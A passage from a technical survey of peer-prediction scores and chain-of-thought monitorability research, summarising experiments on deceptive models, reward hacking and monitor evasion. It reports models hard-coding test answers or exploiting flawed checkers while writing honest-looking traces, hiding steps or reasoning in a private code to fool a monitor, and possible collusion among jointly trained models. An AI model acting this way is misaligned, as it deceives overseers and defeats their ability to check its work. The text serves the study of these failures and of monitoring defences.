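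The four-option example shows how the result can depend on the majority. Suppose there are four participants and the expert expects any two of them to agree 70% of the time. Each liar picks one of the three false options at random, so two liars agree on a third of the questions. The table shows each participant's average total over its three peers.

| Liars among the four | Each honest model | Each liar |
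|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −2.40 |
| 2 | −1.15 | −1.87 |
| 3 | −2.40 | −1.33 |

Honest models still score higher when two of the four models lie, because honest models agree on the one right answer while liars can give different wrong ones. But if the two liars agree on the same false answers, each scores −0.57 and beats both honest models. Honest models also lose when three of the four lie.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. With SmolLM 360M, a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. With this expert, a participant generally raised its score by switching from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same,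 even when most of the others were deceptive.

They also tested three honest and three deceptive models from different families and again found that weaker experts did better. They take this as evidence that the method does more than reward similarity to the majority. But even with equal numbers, the honest models still benefit from similarity if their answers resemble each other more than independent lies do. A stronger test would have the deceptive models tell the same lies, as models with shared errors might do without coordinating.

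The method can therefore work without an honest majority, but an evaluator can't rely on that. People, or models that passed a separate check, could provide a core of honest reports.

### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues turned the score into a training signal by ranking the participants' answers to each question and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

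An 8B model was first made untruthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained on 120,000 pairs. The expert that scored the answers, SmolLM 135M, is about 60 times smaller. The original model's accuracy was 50.8%.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
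| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Pairs chosen by an LLM judge worked less well, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters. The score was therefore informative enough about truthfulness to undo about half of the damage without an answer key or a strong judge.

The experiment favoured the method in two ways. Three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest, so most high-scoring answers probably came from honest models. The pairs were also fixed before retraining began, so training could not reward new answers that the expert overrated. This training applied little optimisation pressure, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to it. They also mention that training ordinary models such as Llama on the score did not change them much, so there is better evidence that such training can restore truthfulness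 than that it can improve it.

### Peer-predictive self-training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a related score to let several small models train each other.

1. The models answer a question in random order, and each one sees the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the group's answer.
2. For each earlier answer, the model that wrote it calculates how much that answer raises the log-probability of the group's answer. Call this gain r.
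3. The model trains on its own answer with the weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). The weight is 0.5 when r is 0, 0.27 when r is 3 and 0.73 when r is −3.
4. The last model trains on the group's answer with full weight.

A high score thus leads to a smaller update. Feng and colleagues explain that a model needs less correction if its answer already points to the group's answer. But this kind of training makes the model's own text more likely, so an answer that points away from the group's answer gets more reinforcement. It is unclear from the formula why reinforcing that answer should correct the model.

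Accuracy nevertheless rose for all three models on all three mathematics benchmarks after five passes through the questions. The benchmarks were SimulEq (systems of equations), MATH-500-Numeric (harder problems with whole-number answers) and MultiArith (arithmetic word problems).

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 13.2 → 15.3% | 12.1 → 14.9% | 21.4 → 25.5% | 3.0 |
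| MATH-500-Numeric | 20.9 → 23.9% | 24.4 → 26.7% | 32.6 → 33.8% | 2.2 |
| MultiArith | 56.6 → 57.5% | 51.0 → 58.7% | 85.8 → 90.2% | 4.3 |

Training on answers that matched a majority vote gave mean gains of only 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 points, so the peer method's gains are unlikely to come merely from extra training on the models' own text. They may still come from letting models read each other's answers. A comparison that kept the sequential procedure but weighted every answer equally would show whether mutual information contributes anything, but none of the comparisons did this.

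The models also trained on the questions from the test benchmarks, though without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. Feng and colleagues leave testing on new questions to future work. Improvement slowed over the five passes, and some models peaked before the last one. Qwen, for example, reached 35.2% on MATH-500-Numeric after the third pass and ended at 33.8%.

The convergence theorem provides no independent evidence that the training is safe. It assumes that each model's ability follows an equation in which ability never falls, so it excludes from the start the possibility that models reinforce each other's mistakes.

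### Why training is a harder test than measurement

A score that makes errors can still be useful for measurement if the errors are small on typical reports or cancel out in an average. Training, however, makes reports with higher scores more likely, so it favors reports whose scores are too high.

Suppose a score is the sum of a report's true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error nearly vanishes when averaged over 1,000 reports. But the highest-scoring report will score about 4.6 above the average, and about 2.3 of that will be error. Training repeats this selection many times, which pushes the model towards text whose scores are too high. With a fixed expert, this could be any text that makes the peers' answers look more predictable than they are.

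Another difficulty is that when several participants are trained together, the whole group can learn to collude. The open problems on Qiu and colleagues' slides include collusion and training the expert along with the participants.

The clearest failures so far involve a simpler reward. *Self-rewarded training*, introduced in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), samples several solutions to a problem and rewards those whose final answer matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two failures of Qwen2.5 3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with this reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula. For each question, all of its sampled solutions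 gave the same final answer, so it received the full reward.

Mutual information would remove the reward for this trick, since constant answers score zero. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the earlier answers in the prompt would let a competent expert predict the 0 without help, so the difference would be close to zero.

Mistakes that vary with the question are harder to remove. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes a model towards the answer it is already most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong. A peer score can have the same effect when the peers share the mistake.

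Using a separate model to provide the reward only partly prevents gaming. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a response according to the probability another model assigns to it, and they argue that a model cannot game this reward by agreeing with itself. It could still game the reward by writing bland text that the other model predicts easily, because no baseline is subtracted to correct for that predictability.

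Rewards based on agreement do not always fail. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation for why majority-vote training can track training on verified answers. In its account, reward errors that point in different directions can cancel across a batch of questions, but a component they share pushes every update the same way. The paper still describes it as unsettled when training without labels works. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses Kong's determinant-based score to guide how several models evaluate another model's answers, without changing any model's weights.

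Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues trained a model to maximise the peer score of new answers it generated during training. Anyone who tries this should hold out some questions with known answers and track accuracy on them throughout training. If the score rises while accuracy falls, that is a sign that the model is exploiting the estimator. With 400 such questions and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ±5 points, so detecting a smaller decline would take more questions.

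## Measuring whether a reasoning trace predicts the answer

Mutual information can also measure how much a model's reasoning trace tells us about the output that follows. Developers use a second language model, called a *monitor*, to read traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitoring can work only if the trace carries information about what the model then does. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a monitor can gain from that information. They also estimate the information without labels or peer reports, and use the estimate as a training reward.

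### How much a trace can help a monitor

Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. Let Y be the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The model generates Z from X, then generates O from X and Z. The property Y depends only on X and O.

Anwar and colleagues define the *uplift* from a trace as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

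0 ≤ uplift ≤ √( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) ).

The right side contains conditional mutual information in nats, with the prompt replacing the topic or synopsis used earlier. If the trace carries 0.02 nats about Y, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.04 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The proof has three steps.

1. Reading the trace changes the probability of each possible value of Y. The best monitor picks the most probable value, so its accuracy can rise by at most the sum of the absolute changes.
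2. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence between the probabilities after and before reading the trace.
3. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence is I(Y; Z | X).

The first step can be tightened. Because probabilities add up to 1, no single probability can change by more than half the sum of the absolute changes. This halves the bound, to 10 percentage points for 0.02 nats, and the halved bound is nearly exact. For example, a trace that lets a monitor predict a balanced yes/no property with 60% accuracy instead of 50% carries about 0.02 nats.

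Higher accuracy requires much more information. For a balanced yes/no property, Anwar and colleagues calculate that 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% at least 0.53 bits and 99% at least 0.92 bits.

A trace can also carry information without raising accuracy, which makes accuracy a poor measure of a monitor when the property is rare. Suppose 5% of outputs involve cheating and 10% of traces look suspicious. Cheating occurs in 40% of the outputs with suspicious traces and about 1% of the rest. The trace then carries 0.076 nats of information about cheating, but "not cheating" is still the best guess in every case, so accuracy stays at 95% and the uplift is 0. Yet a person who checked only the outputs with suspicious traces would find 80% of the cheating.

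### Why information about the output is not enough

Calculating I(Y; Z | X) requires labels for Y, which a developer often lacks. Anwar and colleagues therefore work with I(O; Z | X), the information that the trace gives about the output as a whole. The chain rule connects the two:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term is the trace's information about everything in the output other than the monitored property. Neither term on the right can be negative, so if I(O; Z | X) is 0, both are 0 and the trace is useless for monitoring any property of the output. A positive value does not guarantee that the trace is useful for monitoring the chosen property, because the value may come entirely from the last term.

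Suppose the output is two independent fair coin flips, the trace reveals the first, and the monitor is meant to predict the second, Y. The trace shares ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats with the output, half of the output's entropy, but provides no information about Y. Similarly, a coding trace could explain which sorting algorithm the program will use when the monitor is meant to detect whether the program deletes files.

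Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that the information reward can encourage information unrelated to the monitored property. Anwar and colleagues partly answer that if training only adds content to a trace and never removes any, an ideal monitor cannot get worse at predicting any property of the output and must get better at predicting at least one. That property may not be the one a developer cares about. They also acknowledge that training may remove old information while adding new information.

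The same gap affects the argument that traces are safe to rely on when a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning. A trace for such a task must carry information about the output, which is necessary but not sufficient for relying on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model did need its trace. A trace can also carry information about the output without being needed, for example if it justifies an answer the model would have given anyway, so finding out whether the model used its trace takes a different kind of test.

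### Two ways a monitor falls short

Anwar and colleagues describe the ideal monitor as first predicting, from the prompt and trace, which outputs the model is likely to produce, then judging whether those outputs have the property. A real monitor can go wrong at either stage and so miss information that the trace contains.

- The *information gap* is the KL divergence between the model's actual distribution of outputs after a trace and the distribution the monitor expects. It is large if the monitor cannot interpret the trace, for example because the model reasons in a private code.
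- The *elicitation error* is the KL divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement of it. It is large if the monitor understands that a program will hard-code two answers but does not recognise this as cheating.

A real monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error)). Unlike the bound on uplift, this bound cannot simply be halved, because a monitor that slightly favors the wrong value loses accuracy equal to the full difference between the two values' probabilities.

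Developers can narrow the information gap by choosing a monitor that resembles the monitored model, or by training the monitor on that model's traces and outputs. Using the monitored model to predict its own outputs removes the gap. To do this, a developer could give the model its own trace, sample several outputs, and have a separate judge check them. A more capable monitor, more computation per trace or clearer instructions can reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect this error to be larger than the information gap currently, because current models are not good at hiding their reasoning in code.

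A stronger monitor does not help if the trace lacks the information. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) replaced their monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. Their two monitorability scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On a task where training had taught models to favour responses from Gemini over those from Claude, the stronger monitor caught no more cases of this bias, because the traces rarely mentioned it.

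In another of their tasks, which used models trained to exceed a word limit, the traces contained information that the monitor missed. Yan and Hewitt gave a model without this training two kinds of trace, one that openly stated the aim and one that only listed many topics to cover. That model exceeded the limit about equally often after both, although the monitor flagged the second kind less reliably.

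#### Checking the output instead

Because Y depends on the output, an ideal monitor that reads the output is never worse than an ideal monitor that reads only the trace. Anwar and colleagues show that its advantage is at most √(2 · I(Y; O | X, Z)), where the information term measures how much the output reveals about Y beyond the trace. The advantage is small for a property that the trace determines, such as which library a program will use when the trace names it. It can be large for details that are determined only as the model writes the output. For instance, a trace may describe a correct recursive algorithm, but the program may crash because of how it passes a large matrix from one step to the next.

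With real monitors the order can reverse, because a trick can be easier to spot in the trace than in the output. A monitor can easily recognise "I will hard-code the two expected answers" in a trace but may miss the same trick in a long program. A careful evaluator would check both texts when both are available.

### Estimating the information from repeated traces

Anwar and colleagues estimate I(O; Z | X) by checking whether an output is more probable after its own trace than after other traces for the same prompt.

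1. Sample K responses to one prompt, each with a trace and an output.
2. Calculate the probability that the model assigns to an output after its own trace.
3. Calculate the probability of the same output after each of the K traces, including its own, and take the average.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the average from the logarithm of the first probability.

In symbols, with π for the model's probabilities, the score of response i is

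Î_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log( (1/K) · Σ π(o_i | z_k, x) ),

where the sum runs over all K traces. The average of the scores estimates the mutual information. The other traces serve as shuffled pairs from the same prompt, so a trace gets no credit for its topic.

The table gives four cases with K = 4.

| Case | After its own trace | After the other three | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace points to its own answer | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 |
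| Every trace leads to the same correct answer | 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |
| Every trace looks sensible, but the model always gives the same cheating answer | 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |
| The trace points away from its own answer | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 |

The second and third cases get the same score, though one model reasons well and the other cheats. If a model's answer never varies, the trace cannot make it any more predictable, so a low score alone does not show that anything is wrong.

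The score is easier to interpret alongside how much the outputs vary. In the first case, the output's average probability of 0.3 corresponds to −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats of surprise for someone who has not seen its trace. The trace removes 0.98 nats, or 81%. In the second and third cases, the trace could remove only 0.05 nats. A score near zero is suspicious when the outputs vary a lot, since something other than the trace must be determining the output. But it does not show whether the model is repeating the same cheat every time.

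The score also cannot exceed ln K, because the average includes the output's own trace and is therefore at least 1/K of the output's probability given that trace. Anwar and colleagues use 16 traces, so their maximum is ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats. The expected estimate is never above the true mutual information, and for long outputs it may be far below. A score at the maximum shows only that the output is far more probable given its own trace than given any of the other 15.

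The method needs no labels. Like GEM, it needs the probabilities a model assigns to given text, but these must come from the monitored model itself, so outside testers can't use it on most closed models. Scoring every output after every trace takes 256 evaluations per prompt.

#### Reading the published values

Anwar and colleagues divide each score by the length of the output so that training does not favour long outputs. The values in their tables are therefore small, and the maximum possible score falls as outputs get longer. For a 100-token output, the maximum is 2.77/100 ≈ 0.028 per token. Comparing two models by these values is risky if one writes longer outputs than the other.

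Some of the published averages for mathematics are negative, between −0.010 and −0.160. Individual scores can be negative, but their expected average cannot, even after dividing by length, if the model samples its outputs from the same probabilities used to score them. The negative averages therefore suggest that the two sets of probabilities differ. The sampling temperature of 1.2 may explain the difference, because it makes unlikely outputs more common than the model's unadjusted probabilities imply. Whatever the cause, the values are better suited to comparing similar training runs than to measuring information in nats.

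### Training with information as a reward

The main experiments test whether rewarding a model for informative traces keeps the traces useful to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, which samples many responses and reinforces those with higher rewards. Their algorithm already samples 16 responses per prompt, so the estimate needs no extra samples.

Each of the three main tasks has a flawed reward that a model can exploit, a behaviour known as *reward hacking*.

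- **Coding.** The model writes short Python programs from the MBPP collection and sees two of the three tests for each problem. The reward depends only on those two tests, so a program that hard-codes the two expected answers gets full marks. Passing the hidden third test counts as real success.
- **Mathematics.** The model answers hard questions from the BigMath collection. The checker accepts the correct answer, but it also accepts any negative number.
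- **Formalisation.** The model translates mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward depends only on whether the translation compiles, so a trivial statement such as "True" succeeds. Real success also requires a language model to judge that the translation preserves the original meaning.

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the first two tasks and the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B on the third. They made hacking easy for the models to discover in two of the tasks. They first fine-tuned the coding model on examples of cheating programs, and they hinted at negative answers in the mathematics prompt.

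For coding and mathematics, the monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which classified whether the trained model was cheating based on the prompt and the trace. In most runs, the trained model also received a *monitor reward* for traces that did not look like cheating, which created an incentive to deceive the monitor. The label-based baseline added a reward whenever the monitor's verdict matched the true label. It indicates what training could achieve if the developer knew which outputs were hacks.

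| Task and reward | Information estimate | Monitor accuracy | Reward hacking | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: flawed reward only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Coding: + monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Coding: + monitor + information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Coding: + monitor + labels | 0.016 | 94% | 5% | 79% |
| Coding: correct reward | 0.015 | 92% | 7% | 78% |
| Mathematics: flawed reward only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% |
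| Mathematics: + monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Mathematics: + monitor + information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Mathematics: + monitor + labels | −0.010 | 94% | 1% | 26% |
| Mathematics: correct reward | −0.011 | 90% | 3% | 24% |
| Formalisation: flawed reward only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Formalisation: + monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Formalisation: + monitor + information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
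| Formalisation: + monitor + labels | 0.018 | 81% | 6% | 32% |
| Formalisation: correct reward | 0.019 | 79% | 7% | 34% |

Training against the monitor failed on every task. The models learned to write honest-looking traces and then cheat in the output. For one coding problem, the trace described a correct general method for removing nested items from a list, but the program contained only the two expected answers.

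Adding the information reward sharply reduced hacking on all three tasks. The results came close to the label-based baseline on mathematics, were somewhat further behind it on coding, and were well behind it on formalisation. Repeating the formalisation experiment with Gemma 4 12B gave a similar result. Hacking fell from 98% with the monitor reward to 18% with the information reward added, and monitor accuracy rose from 2% to 51%.

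However, real success was lower with the information reward than with the correct reward on every task, for example 71% against 78% on coding. The information reward itself may cause some of this gap, because a model gets none of it for a question it always answers correctly. When Anwar and colleagues set the weight of the information reward too high for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the traces became very simple, many programs failed even the visible tests, and the monitor became less accurate.

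#### Traces that mislead without any pressure to do so

On mathematics and formalisation, monitor accuracy collapsed even without the monitor reward. The traces still contained sensible reasoning, but the outputs exploited the flaw. Developers have mostly worried about a different case, in which models hide their intentions because training penalises suspicious traces.

Yan and Hewitt independently found the same thing. They trained two gpt-oss models and NVIDIA's Nemotron on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one, and never used a monitor in training. By the end, the models trained with the flawed reward hacked 87% of the time on average, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the task with a word limit, some outputs were three times too long even though their traces were mainly about how to stay within it. The problem persisted when they removed the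 limit from the prompt, so it does not require an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward.

Coding was the exception. With the flawed reward alone, the coding model cheated openly, writing in one trace that it could "hardcode the results". The monitor was right 92% of the time, although the information estimate was almost zero.

### What the accuracy figures can hide

A monitor's accuracy depends on how common hacking is, and the information reward drastically changed the hacking rate. In the coding run with that reward, 12% of outputs were hacks, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the real monitor. In mathematics, such a monitor would be right 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the real one. In formalisation, it would be right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the real one.

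The monitor's accuracy and the hacking rate together determine a range for the share of hacks it could have caught. The table shows these ranges, assuming both figures use the same definition of a hack.

| Task | Flawed reward only | + monitor | + monitor + information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 92–97% | 1–40% | 7–100% |
| Mathematics | 31–32% | 3–7% | 0–100% |
| Formalisation | 1–19% | 0–1% | 0–100% |

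The figures are therefore good evidence that the information reward reduces hacking, but they give little evidence of whether the monitor catches the hacks that remain. They also imply that the monitor flagged at least 31% of the formalisation outputs that were not hacks.

Other results give some direct support. In runs with a 3-billion-parameter coding model and no monitor reward, the information reward generally lowered the share of hacks that the monitor missed but raised the share of false alarms. Anwar and colleagues also show one hack that the monitor caught, where the trace from an information-reward run openly proposes hard-coding, and another that it missed. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

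#### The estimate as a diagnostic

The results suggest that a developer can't skip the training and rely on the estimate alone to tell whether a model's traces are trustworthy. On formalisation, training with the flawed reward and training with the correct one both gave an estimate of 0.019, but the monitor was right 16% of the time in one case and 79% in the other. On coding, the lowest estimate came with one of the highest accuracies.

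The estimate was more useful for following a single training run. With the monitor reward, it fell together with monitor accuracy. Their average correlation within a moving window was 0.84 on coding, 0.48 on mathematics and only 0.08 on formalisation. A sudden drop in the estimate is therefore a reason to look at the traces, but a stable estimate is only weak evidence that monitor accuracy has held steady.

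The correlation nearly disappeared once training rewarded the information directly, falling to 0.19 on coding and −0.12 on mathematics. Anwar and colleagues see this as a sign that the reward breaks the link between monitoring and concealment. A less favourable reading is that training on the estimate may have made it less reliable, which is also a risk with peer scores. Part of the drop may also be statistical, because consistently high accuracy leaves little variation to correlate with.

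Rating how complete a trace looks cannot replace measuring whether it predicts the answer. GPT-5.4-mini rated how fully each trace covered the steps towards the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. For mathematics, traces from the monitor-reward run scored 3.27 and those from the information-reward run scored 3.33. Yet the monitor-reward model hacked 97% of the time, and the monitor caught at most 7% of its hacks.

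### A task that rewards concealment

The information reward can work only if the model can satisfy all its rewards at once. In the three main tasks, the model can do this by solving the problem honestly and explaining how. Anwar and colleagues designed a fourth task to remove that option. The model solves simple equations with one unknown, and the monitor reads the trace to predict whether the final answer will be correct. The model earns rewards for answering correctly and for making the monitor expect a wrong answer.

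Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do steps without writing them in its traces. The monitor rejected nearly all the traces, but the model still answered almost 60% of the questions correctly, down from nearly 100% when it had no reason to deceive the monitor.

With the information reward added, five runs ended in three different ways:

- In one run the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. It wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations.
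- In three runs it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes into the trace and ignoring them in the final answer.
- In one run it wrote traces that the monitor could not interpret. It also failed at the task, yet this run had by far the highest information estimate.

The last run exposes a weakness in the method. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace in a private code counts as highly informative if the model can decode it. The reward therefore increases the information in the trace but does not address the information gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor, so that text this other model cannot interpret would not count as informative. They did not test this, and expect it to make estimation and training harder.

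For a 7-billion-parameter model, the monitor's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. With the original prompt, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of the traces even with the information reward. When the prompt warned the monitor about missing steps, the information reward restored almost all of the monitor's accuracy. With the same warning but no information reward, the model still fooled the monitor 90% of the time.

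### Whether models game the reward

A model could raise its score without making its reasoning any more useful, for instance by stating its answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues checked for such copying in the three main tasks by comparing models trained with the information reward to those trained with the correct reward. The information reward did not increase copying on coding or mathematics, but on formalisation it led to 53% of traces containing the complete output, compared with none under the correct reward. Many of these copies seem to be drafts, since they tend to appear partway through the trace and the model sometimes revises them. When the researchers deleted all copied passages, monitor accuracy changed by less than two points on every task.

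They also trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. The prompts told it about the reward, and one also described how someone might exploit it. The model repeated its answers more often, and a judge labelled about 1% of traces as deliberate attempts to game the reward. The average estimate was 14% to 26% higher than with an ordinary prompt, a difference that Anwar and colleagues do not consider meaningful. They conclude that gaming is possible but rare in current models. One reason may be that the score compares traces for the same question, so repeating an answer doesn't raise the score if every other trace leads to the same answer.

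These tests covered 500 steps of training on one model. They provide little evidence about longer training or about models that are better at finding and exploiting flaws.

### Other ways to train for monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses the same estimator but changes what training rewards. Training can raise the average information by improving only traces that are already informative, so the method concentrates on the least informative traces and caps the reward for the others. It also applies the information reward only to the words of the trace, because the model could otherwise raise the score by changing its outputs, for example by making them more varied, instead of explaining them better. A separate penalty discourages changes to the outputs.

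Yan and Hewitt instead use reward description training, in which a language model compares high-reward and low-reward outputs and describes what seems to earn a high reward. Training then restarts with this description in the prompt for half of the responses, and the model learns from those responses as if the description had not been there. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85% on average. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the main gain was that they did so openly. The monitor also raised more false alarms on some correctly trained models, particularly on the task of judging responses.

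Fu and colleagues use pairs of prompts with and without a specific change, such as a hint about the answer or pressure to perform badly, to train models to describe how the change affected them. In one version, a copy of the model receives extra guidance to explain the hint's role, and the original model learns from the traces the copy writes. This training targets the monitored property more directly than I(O; Z | X) does, but the developer must know in advance which influences to include.

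They also show that a common measure can overstate monitorability. A model might have given the hinted answer without the hint, so a monitor's detections may be for answers that the hint didn't cause. Let d be the share of hinted answers for which the monitor detects the hint's influence. Let R be the hint's relative effect, defined as the increase in the answer's frequency when the hint is added, divided by its frequency with the hint. The detection rate for answers that the hint caused then lies between (d + R − 1)/R and d/R, with the lower limit replaced by 0 if it is negative and the upper limit by 1 if it exceeds 1.

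Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 80% of runs with a hint and 40% without, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of the hinted cases. R is (80 − 40)/80 = 0.5, so the detection rate for the answers that the hint caused could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The common measure reports only the upper limit. Under one of Fu and colleagues' training methods, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points on a logic task, while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6. Yan and Hewitt also use the upper limit, but on two of their three tasks the correctly trained models never hacked, so R is 1 and the two limits are equal.

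## Checking whether the model used its reasoning trace

A trace can predict an answer perfectly without having helped to produce it. Take the earlier example of a model that rejects a paper because the university is obscure, after writing a trace about weak experiments. Suppose it reviews many papers, rejects half of them, and always gives the verdict its trace argues for. Two causal pictures fit these reviews equally well:

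- The trace produces the verdict: paper → trace → verdict.
- A hidden decision produces both: trace ← hidden decision → verdict.

In both pictures, half of the reviews pair a critical trace with a rejection, and the other half a favourable trace with an acceptance. If we count only whether the trace is critical or favourable, its mutual information with the verdict is 1 bit in both pictures, and the TVD-MI is 0.5. Every f-mutual information depends only on the joint distribution of trace and verdict, which is the same in both, so more reviews can't separate the two pictures. An intervention can separate them. If someone replaces a critical trace with a favourable one and lets the model continue, the verdict changes every time in the first picture and never in the second.

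Conditioning on the prompt, as I(O; Z | X) does, only partly helps. If the prompt alone determines the decision, the decision is the same in every sample, so the trace adds no information about it. But a positive value does not show that the argument in the trace affected the decision. The first few sampled words might make the model likely to reject, and the rest of the trace might only justify that rejection. The estimate would still be positive, because it measures the trace as a whole, even though only the opening words had any effect.

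### Sufficient, complete and necessary

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three requirements:

- The trace is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(O | Z) is low.
- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing once the trace is known, so I(X; O | Z) is close to 0.
- It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer.

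A justification that always matches a hidden decision meets the first two requirements, because it leaves no uncertainty about the verdict for the prompt to reduce. It fails only the third requirement, which Jia and colleagues point out can't be tested by reading transcripts, however many there are.

The researchers tried two measures of necessity, or how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. One blocks the model's access to the trace while it answers, and calculates the KL divergence between its answer probabilities with and without that access. The other uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace. The researchers compared these measures with the judgments of four language models on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. The four models judged that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases,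 against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient measure also ranked Qwen higher, but the KL measure ranked it significantly lower.

The gradient measure's correct ranking is only weak support for it, because ranking two models at random would give the right order half the time. The KL measure's failure is more useful, as a warning that removing an entire trace puts the model in an unusual situation, where its answer may reveal little about how it normally uses a trace.

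### Editing the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested necessity by inserting text into traces in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that nearly always appears in the answers. They began the trace with a hint, a sentence telling the model to leave that item out. *Extreme* hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, while *plausible* hints gave a milder one, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. Three reasoning models answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, for 45,000 responses in total.

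After each of the 30,000 responses with a hint, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing. Another language model judged whether the first model gave the injected reason as its own.

| Model | Item present, no hint | Item present, extreme hint | Item present, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
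| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Text in the trace can clearly change the answer. This does not show that a model's ordinary reasoning changes it, because an explicit order to omit Einstein is much harder to ignore than one step in an argument.

The acknowledgement rates cover all responses with a hint, including those that still mentioned the item and so had no omission to explain. Counting only omissions could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints from 35% to as much as 63%. For extreme hints, the average over the three models would rise only from 8% to about 9%, so the finding that over 90% went unacknowledged still holds. That finding concerns the explanations the models gave afterwards, and anyone reading the trace itself would have seen the hint. Chat software often deletes earlier traces before the next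 question, so a repeat of the experiment should confirm that the model still had access to its trace.

Editing a trace can wrongly suggest that a model uses it, or that it doesn't. A model that normally answers from the prompt alone might still obey a direct order inserted into its trace, so the edit would change its answer. Another model might use its trace but work out the answer afresh when the trace looks damaged, so the edit would leave its answer unchanged. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model that uses its trace and one that doesn't would respond identically to every intervention in a test, no detector based on those responses can tell them apart. Using several kinds of edit makes identical responses less likely, and the model's internal activations can provide evidence that its responses don't.

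### What expert labels measure

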